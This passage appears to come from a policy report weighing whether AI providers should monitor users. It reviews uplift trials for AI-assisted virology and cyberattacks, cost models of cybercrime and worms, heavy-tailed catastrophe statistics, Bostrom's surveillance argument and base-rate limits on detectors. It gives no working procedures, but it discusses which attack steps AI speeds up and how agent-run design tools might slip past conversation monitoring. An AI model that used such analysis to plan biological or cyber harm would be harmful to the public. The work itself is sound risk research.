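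*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Righetti was a senior author. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and worked in a real laboratory. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received training only in safety and how to use AI. They worked on separate tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

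Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

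The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the top of the margin of error, AI could have raised the completion rate by about ten percentage points, the same increase as in Righetti's scenario. But the tasks were easier than his, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help that fell well short of his threshold, even though one of the models had already passed the virology test.

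Part of the explanation is that the models often gave wrong advice, including recommending the wrong materials and the wrong method. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found this by reviewing the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project between RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. Models from 2026 were more accurate. This makes the trial less reassuring about current AI, because bad advice is the obstacle that a better model removes most directly.

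Lack of hands-on skill may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support. More than half the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on experience, though far fewer completed the whole sequence.

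AI already makes a large difference to biology work done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices had up to 13 hours to complete such tasks. Those with AI did much better than those with only the internet and beat experts on several of the tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI made the novices 4.16 times more accurate. The AI models often did even better without a human.

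Companies' own tests have not yet shown whether AI's help with planning leads to success in the laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The comparison is sensible because a new model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But the trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

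OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, also from November, includes more ambitious tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of them. In one, the model has to predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments, and in another it has to invent new methods in computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project, using harmless organisms, the model can carry out alone. None of the three measures what a novice could do with the model in a real laboratory.

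### Why better advice adds less than it seems

Making a virus takes both correct instructions and the ability to carry them out. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of working out the right procedure and a 5% chance of then carrying it out successfully, which gives an overall chance of 1%. An AI model that always gave the right procedure would raise the overall chance to 5%, and better instructions could not raise it further. The attacker would still have to get the materials and avoid the police.

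Attackers' impatience also limits how much AI helps them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of making the virus was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Most attackers would quit long before the year was up. To change the total much, AI would have to get novices to succeed within three to six months, which is harder than helping the few who would have kept going anyway.

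In Righetti's estimate, if AI raises the science graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.47%. The risk only triples, even though the graduates' success rate rises elevenfold, because biologists account for about three-quarters of the expected releases in the baseline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters who considered a repeat of the laboratory trial similarly associated a fivefold improvement in novices' performance with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers, which suggests that laboratory evidence can reduce at least some of the disagreement.

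The rest of the increase in Righetti's scenario comes from assumptions that laboratory trials can't test. If AI made all three groups more capable but no more willing, the yearly chance would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the total increase depends on his guess that easier attacks would tempt twice as many people without a biology doctorate. Some of his reviewers declined to raise that number because they thought doing so was too speculative.

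### What would raise the estimate

A larger increase in people's willingness to attempt an attack would raise the estimated death toll sharply. In Righetti's simulations, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only the science graduates' laboratory success rate is raised, to 10%. It passes 100,000 if one graduate in a million also tries each year, about 30 times his baseline estimate. Publicity could make more people willing to try. Righetti points to research suggesting that news coverage of mass shootings and suicides leads to imitation, though he also notes that COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

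AI could also make the physical work easier, for example by watching a novice through a camera and correcting their technique. If machines did the work instead, hands-on skill would matter much less, so the laboratory project in OpenAI's tests deserves attention even though it was simulated.

A third possibility is that AI helps someone find a more dangerous virus. Righetti models this by raising the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30% and the deaths from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly probability rises only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. The extra harm over the baseline is valued at about $440 billion a year. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes one way this could happen. AI agents that write and run software can operate specialised biological design programs for people who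 couldn't use them unaided. A provider that monitors conversations may have trouble detecting this, because the work may look like ordinary programming.

GovAI proposes putting more effort into physical chokepoints, such as requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to check their orders, alongside safeguards in AI models. These checks apply to an attacker whichever AI model they used, or if they used none. They would also leave less harm for monitoring to prevent. If mandatory DNA screening halved the $100 billion, each 1% of the remaining risk that monitoring removed would be worth 50 cents per user instead of $1.

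## Estimating the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks, unlike man-made epidemics, happen every day and leave records. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) draws on a British government survey in which 43% of businesses reported a breach in the past year. Of those, 16% suffered some harm, and their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. Victims also report attacks to the police and claim on their insurance, so researchers can start from existing losses and estimate how much AI adds to them.

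AI may also reduce those losses. A software company can use a model to look for flaws in its own product and fix them before a criminal finds them.

### What cybercrime already costs

Lukosiute and colleagues compared 27 earlier estimates and then produced their own estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide. Individuals lose $200 billion, businesses spend or lose another $200 billion when attacked, and extra protection costs $100 billion. The 90% range is $100 billion to $1 trillion, partly because they had to extrapolate from British and American surveys to the whole world. The total excludes stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations.

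The $200 billion figure for individuals may be too low. The American survey behind it covered six kinds of crime, which made up 30% of reported cases in 2019 but only 14% in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues list the 14% among their inputs but divide by 30%. Dividing by 14% would give about $440 billion.

With losses this large, even a small percentage increase would be costly. If AI added 2% to the $500 billion, the extra cost would be $10 billion a year. A 20% increase would cost $100 billion a year, the same as Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted epidemics.

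### Attacks, success and harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from each type of cyberattack as:

expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI, and add up the differences. An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every stage, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage after reaching it.

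Suppose criminals attack 1,000 companies a year. They have a 50% chance of getting into the network, a 40% chance of then taking control of it, a 50% chance of locking the files and a 50% chance of getting paid, so each attack has a 5% chance of success. At $100,000 for each success, the expected harm is $5 million a year. If AI doubles the chance of taking control to 80%, the harm also doubles, to $10 million. If AI also lets the criminals attack 1,200 companies instead of 1,000, the harm rises to $12 million. But where attackers already succeed 90% of the time, raising their success rate to 100% would increase the harm by only 11%.

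Attackers can complete some stages of an attack in more than one way. If a deceptive email gets an attacker in 30% of the time and an unpatched flaw works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 44%, assuming the two are independent. Doubling the flaw's success rate to 40% raises this to only 58%.

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimated what AI would add. They used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as their example. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. This table groups their ten types into four.

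| Type of attack | Existing harm a year | Extra harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small companies | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Disruption of infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
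| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues estimate that nearly three-quarters of the extra harm comes from ordinary crime, and almost none from attacks that could count as catastrophic. Both results depend on numbers they chose for illustration. For example, they assumed that only 0.2% of the extra attacks on infrastructure would succeed, compared with 10% of existing ones. They also chose the ten existing harms to add up to $500 billion. As a result, their table implies more than one $10 billion attack every year, though the most damaging attack on record probably cost about that much.

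The $67.9 billion estimate could also be far too low or far too high. It counts only the additional attacks that AI makes possible. If existing attackers also used AI and reached the same success rates, the extra harm would be about $164 billion. The estimate also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defences prevented half of the extra harm in the top row, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

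The harm estimate is also only weakly tied to the model's measured ability. Multiplying the stage-by-stage estimates for an attack on a large company gives a success rate of 8.4%, while the simulated attack gave 60%. Anterola and colleagues used the 60% and left the discrepancy as an open question. Even if the model had failed the simulation every time, their total would still be $49.9 billion.

### Estimates from expert judgement

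Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, built more detailed models of the same kind for nine types of attack, from an amateur redirecting invoices to a state spying on its rivals (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). In their model of ransomware against small companies, 10 groups working without AI each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed and each success costs $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year.

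Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how these numbers would change if AI could solve particular problems from two standard hacking tests. The experts covered only this kind of attack. For the other eight kinds, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

They found that the AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected harm from seven of the nine kinds of attack. It seemed to reduce the harm from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies. These reductions may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. In the one case that both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large.

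Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They didn't account for better defences or the safeguards on AI models, and they didn't model the most extreme losses separately. The AI they considered is also out of date. Sonnet 4.5 could solve about 60% of the problems in one of the two tests, and by mid-2026 the best models could solve about 93%.

### Worms and blackouts

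The most damaging cyberattacks so far were probably WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves). Both appeared in 2017, after someone leaked hacking tools built by the US National Security Agency. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry could have been far worse, but it contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours.

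The hardest part of making such a worm is writing the exploit, code that uses a flaw in widely used software to give the attacker extensive control over it without anyone clicking on anything. Few people can write one, but people willing to use one may be easier to find than people willing to carry out a biological attack. Between 1998 and 2005, when computers were less secure, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines.

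Halstead and Righetti asked about 20 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write such an exploit within three months. Using the answers, they modeled an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year in the expected damage from the first major worm. When the respondents directly estimated the damage from all worms, their median estimates were two to five times as high with the AI capability as without it, reaching tens of billions of dollars. Their estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

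The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider that date too late, and can't rule out that a model like Mythos would already qualify if anyone could download it without safeguards. Their estimates, like Righetti's biological ones, describe the risk before companies add safeguards.

Better AI would probably help attackers most in the short term. It speeds up both writing exploits and fixing flaws, but does less to get people to install the fixes. Halstead and Righetti expect a more capable model to raise the risk for up to about three months after its release, but are unsure about the longer term.

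An attack on a power grid could do more harm than a worm, but there is even less historical evidence for estimating that harm. A 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, defines a catastrophic attack on the American grid as a blackout affecting about 100 million people for a week. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Smaller attacks can still be serious for a country. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the example of Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware campaign against its government.

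### Estimating losses from events that have never happened

Insurers already estimate the cost of some disasters that have never happened. One American terrorism insurance programme asked each insurer to work out its likely losses from property damage, closed businesses and injured workers if a car bomb spread radioactive material in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. The programme specified the street corner and the wind direction.

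*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a routine process for estimating the losses from possible AI catastrophes. One team would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results. The two teams would work independently and repeat the process, so that more events move from "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed". The paper describes the total loss over a period as the sum of the losses from each event, where both the number of events and the size of each loss are uncertain.

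Halstead and Righetti use a similar estimate from the insurance market Lloyd's to set a rough upper limit of $150 billion on the damage from a worm. In the Lloyd's scenarios, the malware infects tens of millions of computers and does about $2,600 of damage per infection. At that rate, $150 billion corresponds to roughly 58 million computers.

This method is better for estimating losses than probabilities. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers had to assume that the bomb had gone off, so they never had to estimate how likely it was. Underwriters pricing an unprecedented attack still need a probability, and a vivid story can make an event seem more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely. However, a good scenario can show which steps an attacker would need AI for, and therefore which requests a provider would have to catch.

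### How much of a loss comes from AI

AI may contribute little to even a very large cyberattack. Suppose hackers steal $6 billion from a bank after months of preparation, and AI helps them with only one step. The loss would be more than half that caused by NotPetya, but only 1.2% of the estimated yearly cost of cybercrime. If AI raised the hackers' chance of success from 40% to 50%, blocking its help would reduce the expected loss by only a fifth.

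Blocking also does harm because, as in biology, legitimate work can look dangerous. Halstead and Righetti point out that both attackers and defenders can use AI to find flaws and write exploits. A researcher who tests a company's software may need much the same help as a criminal, so a provider that refuses both also delays repairs.

### Which losses could justify monitoring everyone

By these estimates, ordinary cybercrime causes more damage than worms. With a billion users, preventing 1% of the $67.9 billion in steady losses from ordinary cybercrime would be worth 68 cents per user a year, compared with 1 to 10 cents for preventing 1% of the extra damage from the first major worm.

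In principle, researchers can also measure steady losses before and after monitoring begins, but Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too poor to show a gradual increase caused by AI. A gradual decrease would be just as hard to see. Preventing 1% of the $67.9 billion would reduce the total cost of cybercrime by only 0.14%. A provider would need a narrower comparison, such as introducing a measure in some countries first and comparing their ransomware insurance claims with those in other countries.

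Steady losses could therefore support automated blocking for everyone (Level 1), if it burdens users very little and trials show that it works. They are a poor reason to store everyone's conversations or verify everyone's identity. Banks, spam filters and software updates already reduce these losses without access to anyone's AI conversations, and a provider can test milder measures before trying more intrusive ones.

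Only the risk of a systemic failure, such as a destructive worm or a long blackout, could justify monitoring everyone more closely to prevent a cyber catastrophe. But these failures are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to show that monitoring had prevented one. Since 2009, only two data-destroying worms have caused at least $1 billion of damage, a rate of about 13% a year. At that rate, there is a 50% chance of seeing none in five years even if monitoring has no effect.

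The current estimates are also too low to justify a heavy burden on users. If monitoring removed a tenth of the extra damage from the first major worm, it would be worth only 10 cents to $1 per user a year. As with virology questions, closely monitoring only the requests for powerful exploits would be easier to justify. Intrusive monitoring of everyone would be justified only if attacks were far worse or far more likely than in these models.

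## When the largest events dominate the estimate

The estimates so far multiply a probability by an average harm. This works well if another decade of records wouldn't change the average much. But for some kinds of harm, called heavy-tailed, a single event can outweigh almost everything else on record, so the average depends mostly on whether such an event has happened yet.

### How the worst case sets the average

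Suppose every event of some kind kills at least 1,000 people, and the chance that an event kills more than *x* people is:

(1,000 ÷ *x*)^*a*

The exponent *a* determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If *a* is 1.4, events ten times as large are about 25 times as rare, so the largest ones add little to the average. If *a* is 0.5, events ten times as large are only about three times as rare, and each tenfold step up in size adds more to the average than the one before. When *a* is 1 or less, but not when it is higher, the average grows without limit as the analyst allows for larger and larger events.

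No event can kill more people than are alive, so the analyst sets a cap at the death toll of the worst event that seems possible and counts any larger toll as equal to the cap.

| Worst conceivable event | Average deaths if *a* = 1.4 | Average deaths if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 3,440 | 199,000 |
| 1 billion deaths | 3,490 | 2 million |
| 8 billion deaths | 3,500 | 5.7 million |

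An analyst who gets the worst case wrong by a factor of a hundred still gets the average right to within 2% if the exponent is 1.4, but gets it wrong by a factor of ten if the exponent is 0.5. Half of the events in the 0.5 column kill fewer than 4,000 people. When the worst case is capped at a billion deaths, half of the average comes from the one event in a thousand that reaches the cap, and a record of a hundred events would probably not include such an event.

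### What the records show

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 to test whether 9/11 was a statistical outlier. The second-largest attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people, less than a fifth as many as 9/11. Clauset and Woodard removed 9/11 from the data, fitted curves to the other attacks that killed at least ten people, and used those curves to calculate the probability of an attack as large as 9/11.

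The exponent, in the terms used here, was 1.4. The curve gave about a 30% chance of at least one attack on the scale of 9/11 in those 40 years. Two other types of curve fitted the data about equally well and gave chances of 19% and 11%, so 9/11 was not a freak event under any of the three. International attacks, in which the attackers and target came from different countries, had an exponent of 0.93. This is just below 1, the dividing line, so their average depends on a cap on attack size.

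An exponent of 1.4 means that the record is a usable guide to the average harm from terrorism as a whole, but the record is a poor guide to an attack with a contagious disease. Extending the curve to 10 million deaths gives a chance of about one in 3.6 billion per attack, or one such attack in nearly two million years at the 2007 rate of about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. But nearly all recorded attackers used weapons such as bombs and guns, which kill only the people within reach, while a virus can spread from each victim to others. The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past. According to *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), critics questioned whether attacks are independent events that all follow one distribution. Clauset and Woodard themselves doubt that the pattern will hold in the long term, partly because technology changes.

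Natural epidemics are a closer comparison. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths in their table, and the three worst epidemics account for nearly three-quarters.

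Their estimate corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62, well below the dividing line. They then used the world's population, 7.7 billion at the time, as the cap, which raised the estimated average from 4.9 million deaths to 7 million. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) concludes that people should not base decisions about such risks on the expected average unless they have a real reason to set the general statistics aside.

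The physicist Álvaro Corral disputes the exponent in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). He shows that a log-normal curve, which always has a finite average, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. He also finds that the exponent rises as he leaves out more of the smaller epidemics, so the data don't determine a single value.

This matters less in practice than it seems to, because Corral's curve also needs a cap on deaths. With his fitted parameters, the average is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, and more than half of that average comes from epidemics that would kill more than the entire world population.

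Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths for an AI-assisted epidemic depends on the same choice. If one engineered epidemic in a hundred killed a billion people, the average would rise by 10 million, to five times his figure. Removing 1% of the extra harm from AI would then be worth nearly $10 per user a year instead of nearly $2. If only one in 10,000 killed that many, the average would rise by just 4%. Laboratory trials and historical records can't show which frequency is closer to the truth.

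### Whether cost-benefit analysis still works

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman used climate change to argue that risks like this can make ordinary cost-benefit analysis unworkable. Analysts could calculate the probability of extreme outcomes if they knew exactly how widely outcomes vary. In practice, they have to infer this from a record with few or no extreme cases. They must therefore allow for the possibility that outcomes vary much more than the record suggests, which gives their estimated distribution a heavier tail.

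Weitzman combines a heavy tail with a common assumption in economics, that losing a given amount hurts people more the less they have left. If the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss can be infinite, a result he calls the Dismal Theorem. There may then be no point beyond which an analyst can ignore the tail and still get nearly the right answer, as there is when the tail is thin. To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put one on saving a life. The result then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows.

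Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a heavy tail alone is not enough to make the expected loss infinite. In his simplified version, α measures how steeply the harm rises as consumption approaches zero, and *k* measures how steeply the probability falls. The expected loss is finite if *k* + 2 is greater than α. For example, it is finite when α is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5, but infinite when α is 3.5 and *k* is 1.

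He also finds the assumption of unlimited harm unrealistic. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all human consumption. Weitzman's assumption implies that the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. But societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus is right that the calculation can still be done for monitoring. The break-even test gives an answer because the number of possible deaths and the value governments put on each are both finite. But Weitzman's warning is still a reason to be cautious about that answer, because changing an assumption about events nobody has seen can change the answer tenfold.

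Nordhaus also points out that the Dismal Theorem does not model policies. If an asteroid is too large for anyone to deflect, its size is no reason to spend more on deflecting asteroids. Likewise, the worst attacks are a reason to monitor only if monitoring would stop them. Suppose that 99 of every 100 attackers would each kill 10,000 people and the last would kill 100 million. A detector that catches the 99 and misses the last prevents 99% of the attacks but less than 1% of the deaths. The most dangerous attacker may also be the most skilled, and so the hardest to detect.

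Weitzman refers readers to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has studied the appeal of worst-case thinking and its proper use. Sunstein uses "probability neglect" to describe people's tendency to react to how terrible an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is, especially when they feel strong emotions. Mueller and Stewart accuse officials of much the same. But in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein also accepts that guarding against the worst case can be reasonable. The case for doing so is strongest when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome would be catastrophic, and avoiding it would not be too burdensome. Automatically blocking a narrow set of virology requests could meet these conditions. Recording everything that everyone types is much harder to defend on these grounds, because it imposes a far greater burden and could itself lead to a terrible outcome.

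### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for universal surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Before physicists did the research, nobody knew that such a bomb was impossible.

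Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The argument for surveillance also assumes that in any large population, a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it, so threats of punishment don't deter them. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If the materials are everywhere and the instructions are public, the only general protection left is to watch people closely enough to stop them in time.

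To show what this might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

The result of the break-even test depends heavily on the worst case. The system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. That is more than ten times Righetti's $100 billion estimate of the yearly harm that AI adds through biological attacks, so even a perfect system would fail the test if that were the only harm it prevented. But if 15% of the world's population died, the loss at $8.75 million per life would be about $10,500 trillion. A system that prevented this would cover its running costs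 if the chance of it happening were one in 9,400 per year. Righetti's scenario for more capable AI would reach that probability if one epidemic in a hundred killed that many people.

Bostrom draws more cautious conclusions than this arithmetic would support. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despotic regimes from rebellion and make people more guarded and conventional, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh such dangers. He suggests that it may be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and closer tracking of key materials.

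He does object to waiting until a black ball appears, because a reliable system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days. One option is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

### How few attackers, and how easy an attack

One reply is that hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes people who would use mass killing to achieve a goal from those who want it for its own sake. Governments may be able to bargain with the first group. The second group is much smaller and probably less competent, and its members are dangerous only if they also have the knowledge and materials. The post adds that terrible attacks already seem feasible but rarely happen. This suggests that they are harder than they look, the people who want them are less capable,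 or existing defences work.

Righetti assumes 0.01 to 0.3 attempts a year per million people, which fits the claim that such people are rare. But even at the lowest rate, a weapon that anyone on Earth could make would lead to about 80 attempts a year, so rarity is not enough protection if the technology is easy to use. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how easy mass destruction will become. It seems to have stayed hard so far, since few novices in the laboratory trial completed even its simplified tasks.

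Future technologies are also more predictable than random draws from an urn. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that researchers could map how technologies depend on one another, find the dangerous ones in advance and steer away from them. He compares this to a mechanic who knows which parts of a car tend to fail without knowing every part. No such map exists yet, and Ćirković accepts that critics may think the task too complex. But governments already know that dangerous pathogens are a likely source of harm, and they can act on that without monitoring everyone, for example by controlling the supply of custom-made DNA.

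### Tyranny as the other worst case

Surveillance could itself lead to catastrophe if a government used it to make its own removal impossible. Such a tyranny might last for generations. Bostrom accepts that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. He quotes a warning that it would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* adds that people who want to do harm would have a reason to seek jobs in the surveillance agency. Officials would also be tempted to use the system against lesser crimes and then against protest.

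Oppression might even create attackers. Ćirković takes this idea from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist who has suffered in China's Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but if he is right, surveillance by an oppressive state would increase the number of attackers.

If a tiny chance of an immense disaster justifies any precaution, then a tiny chance that surveillance leads to permanent tyranny is enough to rule it out. An argument for surveillance that relies only on the worst case therefore fails, because the same reasoning supports the opposite conclusion.

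The objection does not show that the two risks are equally large, because that depends on their probabilities, and even very small probabilities matter. Suppose a programme of state access (Level 5) cut a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of devastation by a tenth. If it also raised the yearly chance of an equally bad tyranny by one in 100,000, that would cancel the benefit, even before counting the programme's cost. Nobody can measure a change that small in either risk. Governments have killed millions of their own citizens, while no terrorist has ever started an epidemic, but this history doesn't show how much a particular monitoring system would add to the danger.

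Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. These safeguards would probably help, though a government that wanted to entrench itself would have a strong reason to remove them.

The danger of tyranny also differs greatly between levels of monitoring. Software that blocks a request and keeps nothing (Level 1) gives a future dictator very little to use. Records that tie every conversation to a verified name (Level 3) would be valuable to a dictator even if only companies held them at first. The tyranny objection is therefore strongest against Levels 3 and 5 and barely applies to Level 1.

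### Several catastrophes at once

AI misuse is only one of the catastrophes that a society might pay to prevent. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that it may be wrong to prevent them all, even if the benefit of preventing each one, considered separately, exceeds the cost. The 2014 version of the paper gives surveillance programmes against nuclear terrorism as an example of a policy to prevent a catastrophe.

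Suppose a society faces ten possible catastrophes and could prevent each with a programme costing 8% of its income. Each programme is worth 10% of income when considered alone, so all ten pass a cost-benefit test. But together they would take 80% of income, and people left with a fifth of what they had would be hurt far more by each further loss than the separate calculations assumed.

Losses of privacy can add up in the same way. A government could make a separate case for scanning AI conversations, bank transfers, laboratory purchases and travel, each to prevent a different catastrophe. Each programme might look tolerable alone, but an official who could combine the records would know far more about everyone than any one programme revealed. The risk of tyranny depends on all the programmes together, so a calculation for AI monitoring has to include existing surveillance.

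## Why most alarms are false, and when that matters

Monitoring can reduce this risk only if it identifies the few attackers among a provider's users. Nearly all the people flagged by even a good detector are innocent, as in the earlier example of ten attackers among a billion users. After 9/11, critics of government surveillance argued that screening a whole population is therefore useless. They were right that nearly all alarms would be false, but whether that makes screening useless depends on what happens to the people it flags.

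### How rarity lowers precision

Call the base rate *t*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of everyone screened, the detector correctly flags a share *t* × *s* and wrongly flags a share (1 − *t*) × *f*. The precision is therefore:

precision = (*t* × *s*) ÷ (*t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of attackers for each harmless person:

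odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (*s* ÷ *f*)

Suppose that 100 of a billion users are attackers, and that a detector flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of harmless users. It would flag 90 attackers and about a million harmless people, so about one in 11,000 flagged users would be an attacker. A flag is strong evidence by most standards, because it multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by 900, but those odds start at about one to 10 million.

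Catching every attacker would raise the precision only from one in 11,000 to one in 10,000. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would make the precision ten times as high.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives an example involving software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. A small network produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from real intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2% are real.

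Axelsson expected that the person on duty would by then ignore the alarms, including the real ones. He cites research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A high false-positive rate can therefore make the whole system less sensitive, because the reviewer may dismiss the flag even when the software has caught an attacker. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

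### The argument against mass surveillance

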